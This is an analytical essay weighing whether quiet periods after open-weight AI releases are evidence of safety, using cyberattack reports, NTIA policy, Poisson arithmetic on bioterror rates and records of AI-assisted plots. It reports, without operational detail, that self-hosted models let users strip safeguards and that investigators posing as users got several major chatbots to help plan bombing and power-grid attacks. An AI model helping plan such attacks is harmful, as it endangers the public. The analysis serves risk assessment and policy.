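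Vague predictions are a problem for sceptics as well. Lambert cited a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and he took this as a sign that the system was working. A proponent of the time-window argument could take the same report as a sign that attacks were overwhelming defenders. If both sides expected responders to be under strain, the report has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't change either side's view.

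He argued more convincingly that the steep rise in disclosed flaws did not mean an equal rise in harm, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

### What observers reported that autumn

| Date in 2026 | Days after GLM-5.3's weights | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | 28 | Patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks (Martin) |
| 29 September | 35 | GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do (Fasano and colleagues) |
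| 6 October | 42 | Little public evidence that much has changed (Lambert) |
| 30 October | 66 | Lambert largely stands by this but is nervous |
| 3 November | 70 | No rise in exploitation to match the rise in flaws found (Martin) |
| 24 November | 91 | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (NCSC) |

In the last row, the NCSC dated the rise to September, which changes how the earlier rows should be read. The rise had probably begun before Lambert's post of 6 October and had certainly begun before the report of 3 November. The report of 22 September may have been right, because the other evidence puts the start around the end of that month. In that case, a British agency with unusually good information took about eight weeks to say publicly that attacks had risen.

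Observers were also watching for different things. The reports of 22 September and 3 November compared attacks with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Someone who watched only for attacks through new flaws could have accurately reported a quiet autumn and still missed the rise, which came through old weaknesses.

The change described in the November statement is closer to the acceleration Lambert expected than to a disaster. Martin reports the NCSC's view that the attackers' tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach, but worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run. Because the attackers mostly used other models, the rise doesn't confirm predictions about GLM-5.3 either.

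The NCSC also said that attacks with these frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that this could change if developers design future ones for stealth. Detection in autumn 2026 may have been unusually good. If attackers switch to quieter tools, seeing no rise in attacks in 2027 will be weaker evidence that there was none than it would have been a year earlier. Defenders can also use the noise to identify the framework but not the model, so it provides little evidence of how many attackers depended on open weights.

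### How officials had treated missing evidence

NTIA had faced a similar lack of evidence in 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on models with widely available weights, and the agency received 332 public comments. It published its conclusions on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) considered restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". NTIA did not treat the lack of demonstrated harm as proof of safety. The report's summary says the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

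Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's view that models' marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even with a perfect forecast of what the models could do. NTIA therefore wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and restrict access or take other measures if the risk grew.

NTIA acknowledged that, under the plan, evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability. By then a restriction could affect only later models.

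NTIA's advice to measure the lag between closed and open models partly addresses this problem. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability first, the government has some months to study it before an open-weight model catches up. That helps only if officials treat the closed model's abilities as reason enough to act, instead of waiting until they see harm from open weights.

Monitoring also puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict release. Under NTIA's approach, developers can keep publishing weights until somebody produces evidence of harm, so any gap in the evidence favours release. This was a sensible default for Llama 3.1, which tests suggested would add little. It is harder to defend for a model like GLM-5.3, because self-hosting hides some of the evidence the government would be waiting for.

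By 2026, officials were less willing to wait for recorded harm. The Five Eyes agencies issued their warning in June, before anyone had reported a general rise in attacks, and Uren read it as an admission that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks fairly well, but CAISI cautioned that people who host the model themselves can get round its safeguards.

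### When silence is strong evidence

Seeing no rise is most informative when the predicted harm is common. Suppose a release was expected to cause 30 extra attacks and investigators can trace only one attack in ten to a model. If each attack has an independent chance of being traced, the probability of tracing none of the 30 is about 4 per cent, so tracing none would be strong evidence against the prediction despite poor detection. If investigators could trace only one in a hundred, that probability would be 74 per cent, and tracing none would be only weak evidence.

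Detection therefore has to be good enough for the number of cases expected, and investigators must have had time to find and report them. Six weeks might be enough for a disaster that stops trains or closes hospitals. For intrusions, the eight-week delay in autumn 2026 suggests waiting at least several months, and espionage may take even longer to detect and report.

Sexual abuse imagery came close to meeting these conditions after Stable Diffusion's release, because specialists were already looking where offenders shared it. If they had found no realistic AI-generated material after a year, they would have had good reason to conclude that the release had added little.

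Both sides need to fix their predictions in advance, with a measure and a deadline, or each can choose the explanation that suits it once the results are in. For example, someone who thinks open weights increase harm might predict that, within six months of the next release of a strong open-weight model, at least a fifth of the AI-assisted intrusions the NCSC investigates will involve a self-hosted model. A sceptic could agree beforehand on what share would be too high to dismiss.

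Brand says that more and more developers keep exclusive access to a model for a few weeks before publishing its weights. Forecasters could use that time to test the finished model and register such predictions.

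## Why a few quiet years say little about mass-casualty attacks

Since Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, no AI-assisted biological or chemical attack is known to have killed large numbers of people. This adds very little to the sceptics' case, because such attacks were already so rare that 2.4 years without one was likely even if open weights had made them several times more common.

### How often groups have tried

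*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The database lists 581 attempts, of which 263 succeeded. Biological weapons were harder to get, with 26 successes in 130 attempts. The paper also cites a survey of the 20th century that found only 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, eight of whom acquired them. The totals depend heavily on what a researcher counts as an attempt, and both sources probably miss many failures, because abandoned plots seldom become public.

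Obtaining a weapon also doesn't guarantee that an attacker can kill many people with it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the American anthrax letters of 2001 as one of the worst biological attacks in history. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others. The suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher with access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic.

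The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and staff than the lone plotters who feature in most worries about chatbots. Righetti puts its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million in today's money. It began working on biological weapons around 1990, but its attempts to produce and spread botulinum toxin failed, and the anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain. The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin, killing about 20 people in attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

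Anyone who had judged Aum Shinrikyo by its record at the end of 1993 would have seen more than three years of effort and no mass-casualty attack, yet the cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway 15 months later. Sceptics can point out that the cult was rich and spent years on biological weapons without success, which suggests that money and published information are not enough to make them.

### Most attacks are small and a few are enormous

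The number of past attacks is a poor guide to future deaths because attacks vary so much in size. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest. The researchers asked whether an attack that large was a freak event or could be expected from the pattern of smaller attacks.

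For attacks that killed at least ten people, the sizes fit a power law:

Pr(x) ∝ x^(−2.4)

The share of attacks killing at least x people therefore falls in proportion to x^(−1.4), so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. Statisticians call a distribution with such a slow decline heavy-tailed. If attack sizes followed a bell curve, as people's heights roughly do, an attack ten times the normal size would practically never happen.

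Under the power law, each deadly attack had about a 0.000027 chance of being as large as the one on New York. Over 13,274 attacks, the expected number of that size is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30 per cent. Other heavy-tailed curves fit the data about as well, and the estimates from all the curves range from 11 to 35 per cent. Clauset and Woodard got a similar result using only attacks from before September 2001. An analyst in 2000 could therefore have worked out that such an attack was quite possible, although more than 30 years of records contained none.

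They also forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021 if terrorism continued at its 2007 level. None occurred, but the forecast implied a 54 to 81 per cent chance of that, so the quiet decade hardly helps to decide which end of the range was right.

Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Clauset and Woodard concede that technology can change the pattern over the long term. People fear that AI will do this, so the historical rate can serve as a starting point but can't show AI's effect on it. Clauset and Woodard also note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size.

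Mass-casualty attacks can cause a high average number of deaths per year even if almost every year passes without any. Righetti estimates that epidemics started by lone attackers cause an average of about 2,000 deaths a year without further AI help, and would cause about 14,000 if AI gave strong help with both laboratory work and planning. In both estimates, about 99 years out of 100 would pass without a death from such an epidemic.

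### What an empty record rules out

The usual way to model rare events is the Poisson model, which assumes that they happen independently and at a constant average rate. The probability of seeing none in t years is:

P(no events in t years) = e^(−λt)

λ is the average number of events a year. If λ is 1, the chance of a quiet 2.4 years is e^(−2.4), or 9 per cent.

The formula also gives the highest rate compatible with a record of no attacks. By convention, researchers reject a rate if it would have left less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attacks. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives λt ≈ 3.0, so the highest compatible rate is about 3 divided by the number of years. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" in 1983 for medical studies in which no patient had suffered a particular complication.

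For the 2.4 years since Llama 3.1 405B was released, the limit is 3 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 attacks a year. The quiet period is good evidence against a rate of two mass-casualty attacks a year, which hardly anyone predicted, but it can't rule out a rate of one a year.

A longer record helps only a little. No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic in the roughly 80 years since the Second World War, which limits the rate to about 3.75 per cent a year. That limit is still more than double the higher of the two expert estimates below, and almost all of those years came before anyone could have asked a language model for help.

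### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

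Suppose that someone is undecided between these two rates. The likelihood ratio after 2.4 quiet years is:

LR = e^(−0.015 × 2.4) / e^(−0.003 × 2.4) = e^(−0.0288) ≈ 0.97

Someone who began by giving the higher rate a 50 per cent probability should now give it 49.3 per cent. Their average estimate of the yearly risk would fall from 0.90 to 0.89 per cent. Reaching a ratio of 1 to 20 would take about 250 quiet years.

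Even this calculation exaggerates what the quiet period shows. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, reports that AI had already reached the virologists' level, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. The model that did so, OpenAI's o3, came out in April 2025, so the higher rate could have applied for only about 1.6 of the 2.4 years. The calculation also assumes that investigators would recognise an epidemic as human-caused, but scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

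The two estimates compare the risk with and without capable AI, but they do not isolate the effect of open weights, since o3 is a closed model. If open weights accounted for a fifth of the increase, it would take about 1,250 quiet years to reach 1 to 20.

The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if frontier models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Because the experts assessed these safeguards together, the lower estimate doesn't show how much closed weights would reduce the risk without the screening.

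Righetti reached similar numbers with a different method, for epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and begin with an attack by one to five people. Righetti multiplied estimates of how many people could make a dangerous virus and avoid being stopped, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often a release would spread. In Righetti's scenario, strong AI help raises the number of capable people elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but raises the yearly risk only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

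### When silence would begin to count

The number of quiet years needed for a ratio of 1 to 20 is 3 divided by the difference between the two rates, so a smaller difference requires more years. The rates in the last two rows of the table are invented.

| Yearly rate without and with AI help | Likelihood ratio after 2.4 quiet years | A 50% belief in the higher rate becomes | Quiet years needed for 1 to 20 |
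|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% and 1.0% (Righetti) | 0.98 | 49.5% | About 350 |
| 0.3% and 1.5% (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.97 | 49.3% | About 250 |
| 1.4% and 13% (top of Righetti's ranges) | 0.76 | 43% | About 26 |
| One attack in 10 years and one in 2 years | 0.38 | 28% | 7.5 |
| 0.3 and 1.5 attacks a year | 0.06 | 5% | 2.5 |

The rates in the last row are 100 times the survey's. Only people who expected attacks that often should have changed their minds by now. A period of 2.4 years without an attack at least halves the odds that the higher of two rates is correct only if the rates differ by at least 0.29 attacks a year.

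### Does this protect every alarming claim?

Sceptics may object that the same arithmetic would make any alarming claim hard to disprove. If someone claimed that open weights had raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.3 to 3 per cent, it would take more than a century of quiet years to cast serious doubt on the claim.

This is true, so claims about rare disasters need other evidence. The arithmetic shows how much the quiet years should change a belief, but it doesn't justify starting at 50 per cent. Someone who thought the higher rate very unlikely in 2024 can reasonably still think so. The 2.4 quiet years also don't prove that open release added nothing to the risk.

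Other evidence can still count against alarming claims. If AI makes biological attacks several times more likely, it should also help novices in laboratory trials, and police should find that it was used in the plots they uncover. If those signs keep failing to appear, people who predict disaster should lower their estimates.

### How good are the forecasts?

Another objection is that 0.3 and 1.5 per cent are little more than educated guesses. Forecasters of cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biology has no such database, so experts must reason about attacks that have never occurred. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of the subject were at an early stage and often speculative.

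Forecasters have erred in both directions. The experts in the first survey expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. In a later survey, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of Active Site's 2025 trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of those with language models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Virologists' forecasts were less accurate than those of generalist forecasters.

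The forecasters also disagreed widely about the risk itself. A quarter put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in expertise. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that generalists in an earlier forecasting tournament mostly gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than specialists did.

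An older example shows how hard it is to judge such forecasts. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. Insurgents in Iraq put chlorine in bombs in 2007, but whether those bombs count depends on whether the forecast meant something much larger. The experts considered five years without an attack equally likely, so even that outcome would not have shown that they were wrong.

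These weaknesses are a good reason not to treat 1.5 per cent as a measurement or base a law on it alone. But they don't make quiet years more informative. If the true rates were ten times lower than the experts think, quiet years would be even less informative, and if the rates were three times higher, the ratio after 2.4 years would still be 0.92.

### Attackers may need longer than 2.4 years

The calculations so far assume that a release could lead to an attack immediately. Righetti cites research showing that an average of 1,900 days, or more than five years, passed between lone terrorists' first preparations and their arrest. For terrorist groups, the average was 370 days. Llama 3.1 405B had been public for about 865 days by early December 2026, and GLM-5.3 for about 100.

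These averages come from people the police eventually caught, and nobody knows how hard they worked before then. But biological projects would probably be slow too. Righetti combines experts' answers about persistence and success, and finds that among science graduates, those willing to spend at least a year on the work account for 63 per cent of the expected successes.

If a release can't lead to an attack for the first two years, only the last 0.4 of the 2.4 quiet years count. The survey's rates then give a likelihood ratio of 0.995. If attackers need three years, the ratio is exactly 1, so the quiet period is no evidence at all. It is reasonable to expect useful AI to shorten the preparation, but even if it cut the delay to nothing, the ratio would only return to 0.97.

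### Plots and arrests

Attempts are much more common than successful attacks, so a change in their number would show up sooner. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it.

Suppose police learn of ten such people every year, and someone predicts that AI will double the number. If police learn of ten again the next year, the likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰ × e^(−10), or about 0.05. One year of complete police records would therefore be enough to reach the 1 to 20 ratio, which takes 250 years to reach by waiting for epidemics. The public record catches perhaps one case in 30, so reaching that ratio from it would take about 30 years. This prediction is narrower, because ricin doesn't spread from person to person,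 but it also concerns whether AI leads more people to attempt biological harm.

A good count would include every case, whether or not AI played a part. For example, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports a federal indictment from October. Investigators could record whether they searched the suspect's devices for AI use, which models they found, and whether any ran locally.

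The closest thing to such a record covers terrorism in general. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, also describes interviews in which Boko Haram militants said they used chatbots a lot, including to improve their explosives. There is no earlier count to compare with, and terrorists' use of AI is rising partly because AI use is rising in general.

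Some of the plots ended in deaths. Tech Against Terrorism found that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the explosion at New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). The table also includes cases from Futurism's *Suspect Fantasized About Arson on ChatGPT Before Setting Deadly Fire*, The Daily Wire's *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant* and Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026), and a Brazilian case described below.

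| Case | AI reportedly used | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2024: teenager detained after writing an attack manifesto | Unnamed chatbot | Unknown |
| Las Vegas, January 2025: soldier blew himself up in a car | ChatGPT | Closed |
| Le Mans, 2025: teenager arrested over planned jihadist attacks | ChatGPT | Closed |
| New Delhi, November 2025: deadly explosion | ChatGPT | Closed |
| Brazil, August 2026: man arrested over a plan to kill his son | ChatGPT | Closed |
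| Montreal, August 2026: teenager arrested over a suspected school attack | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| "Doomsday prepper", reported November 2026: police raid and evacuation of 80 properties | ChatGPT | Closed |

Every model named in these cases is closed, and none of the cases involved an epidemic. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so it would probably appear most often even if open-weight models were equally useful to attackers. Police who search a suspect's computer can find a self-hosted model as well as a ChatGPT history, so arrests are a fairer sample than the cases AI companies publish. Seven cases are still far too few to estimate what share of plotters use open-weight models.

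In the Brazilian case, ChatGPT's safety system raised an alarm about the man's plans (Barić, 2026, *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik*). He had discussed them with the chatbot for two months before OpenAI informed the FBI (Uçar, 2026, *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi!*). Nobody would have received that warning if he had run a model on his own computer.

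However, closed services do not reliably refuse to help plan attacks. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, describes a test in which federal investigators posed as ordinary users. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all helped them plan a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid. If closed models will help with a bomb plot, an open-weight model of similar ability adds less danger than it would if they refused.

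Biology may be different. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards may not be enough. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a New York Times report that biosecurity experts obtained detailed suggestions about dangerous pathogens from public chatbots. If the safeguards do work, publishing the weights of an equally capable model would remove a barrier.

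### DNA orders and laboratory trials

Companies that make synthetic DNA could give a warning before the police have anything to investigate. Many already check orders for dangerous sequences, and they could publish how many they refuse or report each month. A rise in that number after the release of a strong open-weight model, especially in orders from customers with no connection to a laboratory, would be worth investigating.

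Righetti notes that companies screen orders differently, so figures on suspicious orders should come from a fixed group of companies that applies the same rules throughout. Most suspicious orders are probably innocent, and a few dangerous ones could go unnoticed among them.

Trials with novices give the most direct evidence on whether AI lowers the technical barrier. Parry and colleagues questioned 65 of their forecasters again after Active Site's result. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, nine had raised it and 30 had not changed it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, a far larger change than 2.4 quiet years should produce.

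They also said their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without. A trial as large as the first, with about 76 people in each group, could easily detect a difference that large.

The trial would probably miss a smaller difference. The forecasters expect 11 per cent of novices with language models to succeed by 2030. A trial would need about 650 people in each group to distinguish that rate from the 6.6 per cent who succeeded with only the internet in 2025.

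To measure what open weights add, researchers would need three groups of novices: one with only the internet, one with a closed model and its normal safeguards, and one with an open-weight model whose refusals had been removed. Comparing the last two groups would show whether publishing the weights gave novices help they couldn't already get. The tasks could use harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms, as Active Site's did.
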